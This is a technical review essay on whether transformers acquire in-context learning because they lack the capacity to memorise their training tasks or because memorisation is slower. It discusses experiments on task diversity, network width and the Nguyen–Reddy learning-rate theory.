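Suppose ridge regression and the memorising predictor are 10 units apart. A network's distance from ridge regression falls from 4 units to 3, and its distance from the memorising predictor falls from 12 to 9. Raventós and colleagues would report that the network has moved closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues would count the same change as a drift towards memorisation, because the network's relative distance has risen from 0.1 to 0.2. Both descriptions are correct, but we can't tell from either where the network will end up.

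Wurgaft and colleagues think that all of their networks would probably move away from ridge regression if trained for long enough. This is an extrapolation, and it is less secure because the relative distance levelled off well before reaching 1 in some of their runs with a constant learning rate.

Carroll and colleagues trained their networks for 150,000 steps. With 128 tasks, the error on new tasks was lowest after 14,700 steps, and the network then went on to memorise. With 512 tasks, the error was lowest after 34,400 steps, but the network stayed close to ridge regression for the rest of the run. If a slightly later turning point had been the only obstacle to memorising, the more than 100,000 remaining steps should have been enough. Carroll and colleagues suggest that networks may also become harder to change partway through training. A network could then fail to memorise despite having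 enough capacity and time, because the early period in which it could still have switched had passed.

Raventós and colleagues found another sign that networks above the threshold have not simply stalled partway through learning. They averaged the weights of two small networks, one trained on K tasks and the other on unlimited tasks, and measured the averaged network's training loss. When K was at least about 2^13, the averaged network did almost as well as the two originals, which suggests that both were in the same low-loss region. With fewer tasks, it did much worse. But the two original networks started from the same weights and differed only in their training tasks, and the test used only their weights at the end of training.

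If a network has not switched to memorising by the end of a finite training run, the run does not show whether the switch is impossible or only very slow. The kinetic explanation predicts that it is very slow.

### How widely the tasks are spread

K doesn't fully measure task diversity, because a thousand nearly identical tasks are less diverse than a thousand very different ones. In *Specialization-Generalization Transition in Exemplar-Based In-Context Learning*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2024) proposed the spread of the tasks as a second measure. Their follow-up, *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), also maps how spread and number interact.

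Their tasks are vectors of length 1 in 10 dimensions, so each task is a point on a sphere. They drew training tasks only from a cap around one pole, then tested the transformer on the whole sphere. With caps reaching less than about 120° from the pole, the transformer did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. With wider caps, it did about equally well everywhere, even on tasks nearly opposite the pole. Noise in the outputs moved this transition to about 135°.

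A 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere's surface in 10 dimensions but only 75% in 3 dimensions. The transition came at about the same angle in both cases, so coverage alone does not explain the result. On a task outside the cap, the optimal predictor for tasks from the cap can do no better than choose the nearest vector inside it. These networks, like those of Raventós and colleagues, therefore generalise by falling short of the optimum for their training data.

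Goddard and colleagues varied both measures together in 480 networks, using between 4 and 2,048 tasks. With too few tasks, the networks failed on new tasks even inside the cap. With many tasks, networks trained on a narrow cap solved new tasks only inside it, while those trained on a wide cap also solved new tasks outside it. At 2,048 tasks, networks with 2, 3 and 10 layers all made this transition at a cap angle of about 120°, so depth, at least, does not determine where it occurs.

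The number of tasks is therefore an incomplete measure of what the training data require of a model. Turnbull and Simon also drew on their kernel theory to delay memorisation in transformers substantially without changing K, by choosing training tasks whose statistics more closely matched those of a normal distribution.

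## Does a larger network need more tasks before in-context learning appears?

If in-context learning appears because a network cannot store all its tasks, a larger network should need more tasks before in-context learning appears. In the linear regression experiments, widening the small network increased the number of tasks needed, but widening the base network did not. Other experiments have found this increase more consistently, which seems at first to support the capacity explanation.

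### Larger networks memorise more tasks

In *The Effect of Model Capacity on the Emergence of In-Context Learning*, Ottlik, Ri and colleagues restricted the capacity of transformers in a simplified statistical setting. When the restriction was tight enough, the transformers learned an estimator suited to new tasks instead of the best one for their training tasks. Ottlik and colleagues attribute this shift to the restricted networks being unable to memorise the training tasks fully.

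Wurgaft and colleagues varied only the size of the MLP. In one of their settings, each task is an urn that contains several types of ball in its own proportions. A training sequence is a series of draws from one urn, and a one-layer transformer predicts the next ball. The memorising predictor estimates which of the K training urns the draws probably came from. The generalising predictor counts the balls of each type drawn so far and adds one to each count. The transformer represents each draw as a vector of 64 numbers, and the researchers gave its MLP 32, 256 or 512 hidden units. Networks with wider MLPs still behaved like the memorising predictor at values of K where those with narrower MLPs had already switched to generalising.

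*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* gives the most detailed figures on width. Its training sequences come from Markov chains with six symbols, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one, so each task is a 6 × 6 table of probabilities. Three major tasks supply 90% of the training sequences, and 2^m minor tasks share the remaining 10%. The researchers trained six-layer transformers of five widths for 30,000 steps. They compared each network's predictions with those of the generalising predictor, which estimates the table from the prompt, and those of the memorising predictor. For each width, they found the value of m at which the network's predictions became closer to the generalising predictor's.

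The table below adds two rough calculations to their results. The first is the parameter count, using the usual estimate of 12 × layers × width². The second, in the last column, is that count divided by the number of values the network would have to store at the transition. Each task has 30 such values, because it has six rows of six probabilities and each row adds up to 1, so five probabilities determine the sixth.

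| Width | Parameters | Transition (m) | Minor tasks at transition | Parameters per value to store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.07 million | 5.0 | 32 | 80 |
| 64 | 0.29 million | 6.4 | 84 | 120 |
| 128 | 1.2 million | 7.2 | 147 | 270 |
| 256 | 4.7 million | 8.3 | 315 | 500 |
| 512 | 18.9 million | 8.6 | 388 | 1,600 |

Every increase in width raised the number of tasks at which in-context learning appeared, as the capacity explanation predicts. But from the narrowest network to the widest, the number of parameters grew 256-fold, while the number of tasks at the transition grew only 12-fold. If each network had switched to in-context learning because it had run out of capacity, the number of parameters per value to be stored (last column) should be roughly constant. It rises twentyfold, to about 1,600 in the widest network. Limited capacity might explain the transition in the narrowest network,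 but it is a poor explanation for the widest.

### Larger networks also memorise faster

A larger network can store more, but it usually also memorises a given set of tasks in fewer training steps, as in the experiments of Basareh and colleagues.

Comparing network sizes at a single training length cannot separate the capacity explanation from the kinetic one. A network with room for 10,000 tasks might memorise only 500 in a training run of fixed length. A network twice as large has room for 20,000 and, if it also memorises twice as fast, stores 1,000 in the same run. The threshold for in-context learning could then double even though neither network was close to full, but it could also double if both were full. This limitation applies to the results of Ottlik and colleagues as much as to the width experiments.

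Training a network of fixed size for longer is more informative, because it gives the network more time to memorise without adding capacity. In the Markov chain experiments, longer training also moved the transition to higher numbers of tasks, so those networks must have had some capacity left at the end of the shorter runs. Another useful test is to change how fast a network memorises without changing its size.

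Even within one network, thresholds may have different causes. Gibson and colleagues identify two thresholds in their transformer. They explain one by a kinetic competition and link the other to the representational capacity of the component that recognises tasks.

### Evidence against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues developed a formula that predicts when a network will switch from generalising to memorising. It treats the two predictors as competing hypotheses about the training data, and the network's output as a weighted average of their predictions. The weights depend on the odds in favour of memorising:

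$$\log\frac{P(\text{mem})}{P(\text{gen})}=\gamma\,t^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(K)\;-\;\ln 2\,\left(C_{\text{mem}}(K)^{\beta}-C_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\right)$$

The term before the minus sign is the evidence for memorising after t training steps. ΔL(K) is the gap in average loss between the two predictors on the training tasks, where the memorising predictor almost always does better. An ideal learner would add this gap to the log-odds for every sequence it saw. Real networks learn less from each successive step, so the formula raises t to the power 1−α, where α is between 0 and 1. The constant γ sets the scale.

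The term after the minus sign penalises complexity. C is the size, in bits, of a compressed file containing a predictor's code and any data it needs. The memorising predictor needs a table of all K tasks, so its file grows with K, while the generalising predictor's file stays the same size. The exponent β determines how strongly the network favours simple predictors.

Early in training, the penalty outweighs the evidence, so the network mostly generalises. (The formula does not cover the very start of training, when the network resembles neither predictor.) The evidence then accumulates until the two terms are equal, which happens at step

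$$t_{\text{switch}}=\left(\frac{\ln 2\,\left(C_{\text{mem}}(K)^{\beta}-C_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\right)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(K)}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

From this, Wurgaft and colleagues predict that the time before memorisation takes over grows faster than linearly with K. More tasks make the table longer, which raises the penalty. They also shrink the loss gap, because a memoriser with many stored tasks predicts more like a generaliser. The exponent then magnifies both effects. For example, if α is 0.5 and doubling the number of tasks raises the penalty by half and cuts the loss gap by a quarter, the ratio in the brackets doubles and the switch takes four times as long.

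To test this prediction, they trained networks on up to 128 urns for 100,000 steps, on 256 urns for 2 million steps and on 512 urns for 10 million. The switching times did grow faster than in proportion to K. The formula fitted less well for the two largest sets, where the networks' progress towards memorisation slowed down. (The K^0.47 law from the regression experiments describes an earlier event, when a network starts to move away from ridge regression.)

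The MLP's width enters the formula through β. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted β separately for each width and found that it fell exponentially as the MLP became wider, although they used only three widths, so the shape of the curve is uncertain. A small change in β can greatly change when the switch happens. Suppose the memorising predictor compresses to 10,000 bits, the generalising predictor to 2,000, and α is again 0.5. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the penalty from about 38 to 13, and the switch comes more than eight times sooner.

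So a wider MLP raises the threshold in this model because it makes the switch to memorisation happen earlier at every K. The formula contains no limit on how many tasks a network can store. As long as memorising gives a lower loss, the network eventually switches to it, and the threshold at the end of a run is the value of K for which the switch takes as long as the run. If the loss gap becomes tiny, the switch may take longer than any practical run, but then memorising would barely lower the loss, whatever the network's capacity.

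Taken literally, the formula supports the kinetic explanation. However, β is a fitted number, and the formula does not predict how it depends on width. An MLP too small to hold the tasks would also fail to memorise them within 100,000 steps, and this failure could appear in the fit as a high β.

With three values fitted per condition, the formula explained on average 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions on linear regression. This close fit does not resolve the question, because the size of a compressed file is a crude measure of how hard a predictor is for a transformer to implement. In the 16-dimensional version of the labelling task, Wurgaft and colleagues had to multiply the generalising predictor's code size by five to get a good fit, because networks trained on few items had memorised them much more readily than expected from the file sizes.

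### Holding the data per task fixed

Raising K while keeping the total amount of training fixed also reduces the data per task. A network that stops memorising may therefore lack the capacity to store more tasks, or it may not have seen each task often enough. The Markov chain experiments separate these two explanations for a network of width 128. In the standard version, the minor tasks share 10% of the training sequences, so each task gets about 0.16% when there are 64 and 0.04% when there are 256. In a second version, the researchers gave every minor task 0.16% of the sequences, however many tasks there were, and kept the total amount of training the same. They scored each network by the logarithm of the ratio of its distance from the memorising predictor to its distance from the generalising predictor, so a negative score means the network is closer to memorising.

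| Minor tasks | Score when they share 10% of the data | Score when each gets 0.16% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4.15 | −1.28 |
| 16 | −2.99 | −1.63 |
| 64 | −1.45 | −1.45 |
| 256 | +0.90 | −0.56 |

When each minor task's share of the data shrank as tasks were added, the network switched to generalising at about 147 tasks. When the share was fixed, a network of the same size was still closer to memorising than to generalising at 256 tasks. The network therefore had enough capacity for a memorising strategy at 147 tasks, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the switch. The four tasks in the first row are easy to store, but the network was much further from pure memorisation when each supplied only 0.16% of the data.

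The experiment cannot test much higher K at 0.16% of the data per task, because 1,024 tasks would need more than 100% of the data. The closest possible run gave 1,024 minor tasks 80% of the sequences, or about 0.08% each, and the network generalised, with a score of +1.75. The researchers conclude that the shrinking data per task drives the transition and that capacity only shifts where it happens. This is reasonable for the range they tested. But the score at a fixed share was closer to zero at 256 tasks than at 64, and the run with 1,024 tasks had both more tasks and less data for each, so a capacity limit above 256 tasks remains possible.

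A task's share of the data affects both how often the network sees it and how much memorising it reduces the training loss, since the loss is an average over sequences. At 256 minor tasks, the fixed share also reduced the major tasks' part of the data from 90% to 60%. The network therefore saw the minor tasks more often and could reduce its loss more by memorising them.

### When a smaller network needs more tasks

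Size also affects how well a network can learn from its prompt. Some small networks cannot do in-context learning, so they will not switch to it even when they cannot store their tasks.

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, made many classification tasks from one set of handwritten digit images. For each task, they applied a random linear transformation to the images and shuffled the labels. They first trained a plain MLP that received one image at a time, with no other examples from the same task. The number of tasks it could fit grew linearly with its size, as expected from the measurements of bits per parameter, but it could not solve new tasks.

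Transformers trained on sequences of images and labels from one task at a time learned to solve new tasks only if they were large and had at least 2^13 (8,192) training tasks. Small transformers did not become good at new tasks even when there were too many training tasks for them to memorise. If exceeding a network's memorisation capacity were enough to produce in-context learning, the small networks should have shown it first.

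Kirsch and colleagues think that how well a network learns in context depends on the size of its state, the information it can carry forward from the examples to its next prediction. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one element at a time, has to compress everything it has read into one vector. A transformer can look back at every position in every layer, so its state grows with the length of the sequence, the number of layers and the size of the vectors that attention compares. Across several architectures, networks with the same state size learned new tasks about equally well, even when their parameter counts differed greatly. After 99 examples from a new digit task, the transformer classified 74% of images correctly and the LSTM 25%.

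Widening a transformer or adding layers increases both its storage and its working memory. More storage can raise the task threshold for in-context learning by helping the network memorise more tasks, while more working memory can lower it by helping the network learn from the prompt. Widening only the MLP, as Wurgaft and colleagues did, mostly avoids mixing these effects because it leaves the attention layers unchanged.

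In-context learning needed enough tasks in these experiments, but too many could delay it past the end of training. The training loss typically stayed almost flat for a long time, around 35,000 steps in one example, then dropped sharply as the network learned to use its prompt. The flat period was longer with more tasks and shorter with larger batches. Some networks trained on many tasks were still in it at the 50,000-step limit and had neither memorised nor generalised.

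Kirsch and colleagues suggest that a little early memorisation helps a network leave the flat period, and that a large number of tasks inhibits this memorisation. When they used the same label order for part of every batch, which gave the network something easy to memorise, the flat period disappeared. Memorisation seems to have helped in-context learning emerge here, whereas in both the capacity and the kinetic explanations it only competes with in-context learning.

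He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, found a similar complication when they varied depth. Their tasks have the form z = ax + by mod 29, where z is the remainder when ax + by is divided by 29. Each pair (a, b) defines a task, so there are 841 tasks. A prompt contains up to 32 examples of x, y and z, and the network has to predict each z. The researchers trained transformers with 2, 4 and 6 layers on some of the tasks and tested them on the others.

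The six-layer network learned to solve new tasks when trained on at least 256 tasks, but with exactly 256 it lost this ability as training continued. The four-layer network kept the ability until the end of training, and the two-layer network failed on new tasks. He et al. attribute the six-layer network's loss to excess capacity, which let it return to memorising. They think the two-layer network failed because it had too little capacity.

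Memorising tasks and learning a method for new ones require different kinds of capacity. The two-layer network failed because it could learn only a crude method for new tasks, which He and colleagues call ratio matching, not because it had memorised the training tasks so well. Ratio matching uses an earlier example whose x and y are both the same multiple of those in the query. If the prompt contains x = 2, y = 3 and z = 10, the network can answer x = 4, y = 6 by doubling 10, but it cannot combine the answers for (1, 0) and (0, 1) to work out the answer for (1, 1). Even with 31 random examples in the prompt, only about two thirds of queries would have a match. The four-layer network learned to combine examples, so it could answer nearly all queries.

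The depth comparison therefore only partly supports the capacity explanation. The six-layer network tended to memorise 256 tasks more than the four-layer one did, as the explanation predicts, though it may also have memorised them faster. But the two-layer network needed more tasks than the four-layer one before it could solve new tasks, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

He and colleagues also suggest that the networks switch to a general method because they fail to store all the tasks. A rough calculation makes this doubtful. In the runs at 256 tasks described above, training covered about 60% of the 841 combinations of x and y for each task. A table of these answers would contain about 630,000 bits. The smallest network, with two layers, has around 6.3 million parameters. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, it could hold 12.6 million bits,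 so it should have room for about 20 such tables. The network also needs parameters to identify the task and look up the answer, and the researchers used strong weight decay, which may have reduced its usable capacity. Together, these would have to reduce the space available for the table by about 95% before storage became the limit.

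## Can in-context learning emerge in a network that could memorise all its data?

One way to test the capacity explanation is to check whether a network that can memorise its whole training set still learns in context. Reddy (2023), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, came close to this test with an earlier version of the labelling task. The network had two attention layers followed by an MLP, which Reddy made three layers deep so that perfect memorisation was possible. When the query's class was unlikely to appear in the prompt, the network memorised the labels perfectly. When the prompt always contained examples of that class, the same network, trained on the same number of classes, relied more on ICL and scored lower on the IWL test. It evidently had enough capacity to memorise the labels in both cases. Reddy suggested that a network learns the two solutions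 at different rates until the loss reaches zero, and ends up relying mostly on the one it learns faster.

Nguyen and Reddy turned this suggestion into a theory that makes numerical predictions, using their simplified labelling task with K random items and a labelled copy of the query in every prompt. In the abstract of their paper, published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, they argue that relative learning rates "rather than capacity constraints" explain the change from memorising to ICL.

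### A threshold near 10,000 items

The network has one attention layer followed by a three-layer ReLU MLP of width 512. Each training step uses 128 sequences of N = 100 examples each. Only the answer to the query counts towards the loss, so the examples in the prompt provide no extra practice at memorising.

The trained network passes the IWL test and fails the ICL test when there are far fewer than 10,000 items, and does the opposite when there are far more. In a run that ends in ICL, accuracy on new items stays near chance for a long time and then jumps to almost 100%.

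Either explanation could produce a threshold like this. To decide between them, Nguyen and Reddy worked out how fast each part of the network learns and how much the parts interfere with each other.

### A model with two separate parts

They replaced the transformer with what they call a minimal model, in which an MLP sees only the query and an attention component only compares the query with the examples. Each produces a logit, a number that is positive if the evidence favours the label +1 and negative if it favours −1. The model adds the two logits and converts the sum into a probability:

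$$P(\text{label}=+1)=\sigma(z_{\text{MLP}}+z_{\text{ATT}}),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The MLP can contribute only by memorising. The attention component knows nothing about particular items, and just two trainable numbers, β and w, describe it:

$$z_{\text{ATT}}=w\sum_{j=1}^{N}a_j\,\ell_j,\qquad a_j=\frac{e^{\beta\,x_j\cdot x_q}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{\beta\,x_k\cdot x_q}}$$

Here x_q is the query, x_j is an item in the prompt and ℓ_j is its label. The product x_j·x_q is about 1 for the copy of the query and about 0 for the other items, because random vectors with many components are nearly at right angles. So β controls how strongly attention concentrates on the copy, and w controls how much the copy's label affects the answer. At β = 0, each of the 100 examples gets 1% of the attention. At β = 5, the copy gets 60%. The model has learned ICL when both β and w are large.

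This is a simplification, and Nguyen and Reddy stress that they did not derive it from the transformer. In the real network, the attention layer's output passes through the MLP, so the two contributions may not simply add up. They therefore tested the minimal model's predictions on the original transformer.

### How attention learns to copy

Training begins with β and w close to zero. For this early period, Nguyen and Reddy approximate the average loss and find that gradient descent changes the two numbers at the rates

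$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta}-c_2w\right),\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{N}\,w\,e^{\beta}.$$

The important quantity is c₁. It is the probability that the MLP, working alone, assigns to the wrong label, averaged over the K training items. At the start the MLP knows nothing and c₁ is ½. As it memorises, c₁ falls towards zero. If the MLP already gives the correct labels an average probability of 99%, c₁ is 0.01 and the attention parameters learn fifty times more slowly than they would have at the start, because there is hardly any error left for them to correct. (The other MLP-dependent quantity, c₂, lies between 0 and 1 and reflects the noise that the irrelevant labels in the prompt add to the answer.)

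The factor 1/N appears because attention initially spreads over the whole prompt. With 100 examples, the one useful label makes up only 1% of what attention passes on, so the training signal for using it is weak.

Before the network can find the copy, it starts learning by following the majority label in the prompt. The labels are random, so a split of 55 to 45 is typical among the 100 items. The query is one of those items, so with that split its label matches the majority 55% of the time. Giving the average label a small positive weight is therefore slightly better than ignoring it, which pushes w above zero. Once w is positive, concentrating on the copy also helps, so β rises. The factor e^β then makes both w and β grow faster and faster.

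Nguyen and Reddy estimate how long this takes by ignoring the c₂ term, which is small at first. Dividing one equation by the other gives dβ/dw = w, so if w starts at zero, β = β₀ + w²/2, where β₀ is the starting value of β. This leaves a single equation for β,

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx\frac{c_1}{N}\sqrt{2(\beta-\beta_0)}\;e^{\beta},$$

and integrating it until β becomes very large gives

$$2\int_0^{t}c_1(t')\,dt'=\sqrt{2\pi}\,N\,e^{-\beta_0}.$$

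The network learns ICL at the time t when the left side equals the right. If there are so many items that the MLP never memorises anything, c₁ stays at ½ and the left side is just t. The right side is therefore t_ICL, the time ICL takes to learn without competition from memorising. For N = 100 and β₀ = 0, t_ICL is about 251 units, where each unit is a fixed number of training steps that the theory does not specify.

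The same equation explains the sudden jump in accuracy. With β₀ = 0 and no memorisation, β reaches 1 after 84% of the learning time, but the copy of the query still gets less than 3% of the attention. After 95% of the time, it gets 7%. Nearly all the visible improvement comes at the end, so a network that is still at chance may have almost finished learning ICL.

### The criterion

Nguyen and Reddy call the integral I_K(t):

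$$I_K(t)=2\int_0^{t}c_1(t')\,dt'$$

It works like a clock for ICL that slows down as the MLP memorises. At first it advances at the same rate as ordinary training time. When the MLP has halved its average error, the clock runs at half speed, and if memorisation becomes complete quickly enough, the clock approaches a final value, I_K(∞), and never passes it. The network learns ICL if the clock reaches t_ICL, so the condition is

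$$t_{\text{ICL}}<I_K(\infty).$$

Suppose the MLP's error falls exponentially, as c₁ = ½e^(−t/T). The clock's final value is then T, and we can calculate when ICL appears if it would take 251 units on its own.

| Final value of the clock, I_K(∞) | When ICL appears |
|---|---|
| 200 | Never |
| 260 | 875 |
| 300 | 544 |
| 500 | 349 |
| 1,000 | 289 |
| Infinite (no memorisation) | 251 |

The MLP memorises quickly enough to prevent ICL only in the first row. The calculation does not include how much the MLP can hold. In every row except the last, the MLP would have memorised the whole dataset if ICL had not appeared first.

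The competition is one-sided at this stage. The MLP's progress slows the attention component, but attention has almost no effect on the MLP until ICL appears, because its contribution to the loss is so small. Afterwards the effect is reversed. The remaining loss, and with it the rate of memorising, shrinks by a factor of e^(−w), which at w = 5 is about 1/150. A network above the threshold can therefore fail the IWL test simply because it has little left to gain from memorising. (It may still do so very slowly, and ICL can then fade if training also penalises large attention weights.)

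Nguyen and Reddy call a network capacity-constrained if I_K(∞) is infinite. In such a network, the MLP always leaves enough error for attention to learn from, so ICL eventually appears, however slowly it is learned. If I_K(∞) is finite, whether ICL appears depends on whether attention or the MLP learns faster.

The name "capacity-constrained" is slightly misleading, because the integral can be infinite for reasons other than a lack of capacity. Nguyen and Reddy point out that the data can make it infinite. If some items are much rarer than others, in proportions that follow Zipf's law with an exponent of 1 or less, the rare items dominate the loss and the network does not memorise them. The integral would also be infinite if c₁ fell only as 1/t, because it would grow as the logarithm of t even though the MLP's error approached zero. A finite integral is good evidence that the MLP has enough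 capacity, since the average error must approach zero for the integral to converge.

### How long the MLP takes

The theory does not predict how fast an MLP memorises, so Nguyen and Reddy measured it. They trained the MLP by itself on item–label pairs, with the same settings as in the transformer, and tracked c₁ for datasets of 500 to 50,000 items. In every case c₁ fell fast enough to give a finite integral. Three runs with different random seeds gave almost identical results.

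By this criterion, the MLP is not capacity-constrained at the transformer's threshold of 10,000 items, or even at 50,000. A finite run can't prove that an integral converges, because the end of the curve must always be extrapolated. But Nguyen and Reddy also checked the MLP's memorisation directly and found it nearly perfect for up to 10,000 items.

The final value of the clock followed a power law:

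$$I_K(\infty)\propto K^{\nu},\qquad \nu\approx0.7$$

Memorisation time grows as the number of items to the power 0.7, so ten times as many items take about five times as long. This relationship continues past the transformer's threshold without an obvious change. If the MLP had been close to full at 10,000 items, memorising should have slowed drastically around there, as it did for Basareh and colleagues' networks near the minimum width.

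An exponent of 0.7 means that each item needs about 19% fewer exposures when the dataset doubles in size. If the MLP stored every item separately and needed a fixed number of exposures for each, the exponent would be 1, and twice as many items would take twice as long. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, found a similar reduction when they trained convolutional networks, a standard type for images, to memorise random labels. The number of times the network had to see each image before reaching 95% training accuracy followed a + b/n, where n is the number of images. For random labels, a was 34.7 and b was about 75,000.

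Total training is n times this figure, or an + b. By this formula, going from 3,125 images to 6,250 multiplies the training needed by about 1.6, close to the MLP's 1.62, but going from 25,000 to 50,000 multiplies it by 1.9. Doubling the dataset less than doubles the training because b is fixed, and b becomes a smaller share of the total as the dataset grows. If the same is true of the MLP, its exponent of 0.7 holds only over a certain range of dataset sizes and would rise towards 1 for larger datasets. Attri and Guth do not know why training grows more slowly than the dataset. It can't be because of anything the images have in common, since the same thing happened with random pixels.

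### Longer prompts raise the threshold

The threshold K\* is the number of items at which memorising and ICL take equally long. Setting I_K(∞) equal to t_ICL gives

$$K^*\propto N^{1/\nu}\,e^{-\beta_0/\nu}.$$

With ν = 0.7, the threshold should grow as N^1.43, so doubling N, the number of examples in the prompt, should multiply it by about 2.7. This is a demanding prediction because the exponent 0.7 came from MLPs trained without prompts. Nguyen and Reddy then trained the full transformer with different values of N and K and located the threshold for each N by fitting a curve to the ICL scores. They measured an exponent of 1.41.

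The result is also hard to reconcile with the capacity explanation, even if one rejects the minimal model. Changing the prompt length does not change the MLP's size or the number of labels to store, so if the threshold marked the point where the MLP was full, it should have stayed in roughly the same place.

The measured exponent puts the threshold for prompts of 50 examples at about 3,800 items, so a network trained on 6,000 items should learn ICL. With prompts of 100 examples, a network of the same size should memorise the same 6,000 items. If the second network has enough room for them, lack of room cannot be why the first learns ICL. A defender of the capacity explanation could correctly reply that longer prompts make ICL harder and so favour memorising, but the outcome then depends on how hard ICL is to learn, not just on how much the MLP can store.

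Nguyen and Reddy also measured how long ICL takes to emerge on its own. They replaced all the items at every training step, which makes memorising useless, and recorded when accuracy on new items passed 95%. As predicted, the median time grew in proportion to N. The same was true of a two-layer transformer.

### How full was the MLP?

We can also compare the number of labels with the capacity figures from earlier experiments. This is my rough estimate, not a measurement by Nguyen and Reddy.

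A three-layer MLP usually means one with three layers of weights, and so two hidden layers. With 63 inputs, a width of 512 and one output, it has

$$63\times512+512\times512+512\approx295{,}000$$

weights, or about 296,000 parameters with biases. (If "three-layer" meant three hidden layers, there would be about 559,000, so the smaller count is the more cautious choice.) Ten thousand random binary labels contain 10,000 bits.

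| Assumed capacity | Bits the MLP could store | Share that 10,000 labels would fill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits per parameter | 592,000 | 1.7% |
| 0.5 bits per parameter | 148,000 | 6.8% |

The first row uses the figure that Allen-Zhu and Li found for language models trained on biographies. The second row's figure comes from a more similar network. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained transformers to memorise random sequences of 100 bits. They counted a sequence as memorised when the network predicted at least 90% of its bits correctly. Capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters. Transformers with 12 layers stored about 1 bit per parameter, and those with one attention layer and a three-layer MLP stored about half a bit. Even at this lower rate, the MLP in the labelling task would be using less than a tenth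 of its capacity at the threshold.

Capacity per parameter depends on the data, the optimiser and the length of training, so the exact percentages don't matter much. For 10,000 labels to fill the MLP, its capacity would have to be about 0.03 bits per parameter, a fifteenth of the lower figure in the table.

Baum's result, that K/d threshold units can produce any labelling of K items with d numbers each, gives a separate check that needs no assumption about bits. For 10,000 items with 63 numbers each, 159 threshold units are enough. Two ReLU units can imitate one threshold unit on a finite set of points, so 318 ReLU units are enough, and the MLP has 512 in its first hidden layer alone. The MLP can therefore represent any labelling of the 10,000 items, and by the same count, of up to about 16,000. This shows only that suitable weights exist, but the MLP-only experiments show that training finds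 them too.

### Why identical networks end up different

Near the threshold, whether a network acquires in-context learning depends on its random seed. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks, identical except for their seeds, on 9,666 items. Some acquired it fairly early, others had not when training stopped at about 450,000 steps, and few acquired it in between.

In the theory, this comes from β₀, which depends on the random starting weights and affects the learning time exponentially. Lowering this starting value by 0.1 lengthens t_ICL by 11% and raises the threshold by 15%. The same number of items can therefore be just above the threshold for one network and just below it for another.

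The lack of intermediate cases follows from the way the clock slows down. In the exponential example, ICL takes more than 1,000 units only if the clock's final value exceeds the required 251 units by less than about 2%. If the final value is higher, ICL appears sooner, and if it is below 251, ICL never appears. Real memorisation may not be exponential. A slower decline in the MLP's error would produce more late successes, but the histogram shows few of them.

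Even without competition from memorising, some networks take far longer than others to learn ICL. If the starting values of β follow a normal distribution, the learning times have a long tail of slow runs, because lowering β₀ by 0.5 lengthens the time by 65% while raising it by 0.5 shortens it by only 39%. The transformers' learning times had such a tail at every prompt length tested.

Capacity alone does not explain why the networks at 9,666 items divide into two groups, because they all have the same capacity and the same amount to store.

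### When ICL fails although memorising is slow

The theory's claim that ICL always appears when the MLP leaves enough error depends on a small detail of the data. Learning starts because the query's label is slightly more likely to be the majority label in the prompt. Nguyen and Reddy removed this clue by giving every prompt exactly 50 labels of each kind. The average label is then always zero, and the approximate loss becomes

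$$\mathcal L'\approx\text{(loss of the MLP alone)}-\frac{c_1}{N}\,w\left(e^{\beta}-1\right).$$

At w = 0 and β = 0, changing either number slightly on its own does not affect the loss. The loss falls only if both become positive or both become negative, so their starting values determine which way training goes. If both become positive, the network learns ICL as before. If both become negative, it attends to every example except the copy of the query and predicts the opposite of their majority label. This works a little, but much less well than finding the copy. It relies on the labels being exactly balanced, so that a query labelled +1 leaves 49 positive and 50 negative labels among the other examples.

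The transformers behaved much as the theory predicts. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 20 networks for each K and counted those whose final ICL accuracy exceeded 75%. The threshold was far higher than with random labels, and many more networks failed. Even with 31,336 items, about three times the usual threshold, many never learned ICL, and some reached only partly successful solutions.

This is hard to explain by the difficulty of memorising alone. The MLP had exactly as much to store as with random labels, and should have memorised it at about the same rate. The difference was how easily the network could start learning to use its prompt. A dataset too large to memorise in the available time makes ICL possible, but the network must also be able to learn ICL.

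### Changing the speed directly

Gibson and colleagues changed the learning speed inside a network while keeping its size and training data the same, whereas longer prompts and balanced labels change the data. Their two-layer transformer predicts sequences from a set of Markov chains. It memorises the chains first when there are fewer than about 94. With more, it first learns a general method of counting which states have followed the current one in the prompt.

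One experiment used smaller weight updates for the part of the first attention layer that looks at the previous state, a part the general method needs early on. This changed only how quickly that part learned, not the network's calculations. The threshold roughly doubled. With the same number of parameters, the network was now memorising about twice as many chains, so it cannot have been full at the original threshold.

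In another experiment, Gibson and colleagues sped up memorising by giving the second MLP the identity of the chain each sequence came from, and the threshold rose about tenfold. I find this result less conclusive because the network no longer has to work out the chain, so memorising may also require less capacity. Slowing the general method does not have this problem.

These networks also split into two groups near the threshold. Of 64 trained on 94 chains, some learned the general method early and others had not learned it after 50,000 steps. So the race isn't limited to labelling tasks or one-layer networks, although capacity seems to set this transformer's second, much higher threshold.

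### What the theory leaves open

The agreement between 1.43 and 1.41 is impressive, but the theory takes the exponent 0.7 from experiment, and Nguyen and Reddy know of no theory that predicts how quickly a typical MLP memorises. They also predict the threshold only up to an unknown constant, so they can say how it changes as the prompt gets longer but not why it is near 10,000.

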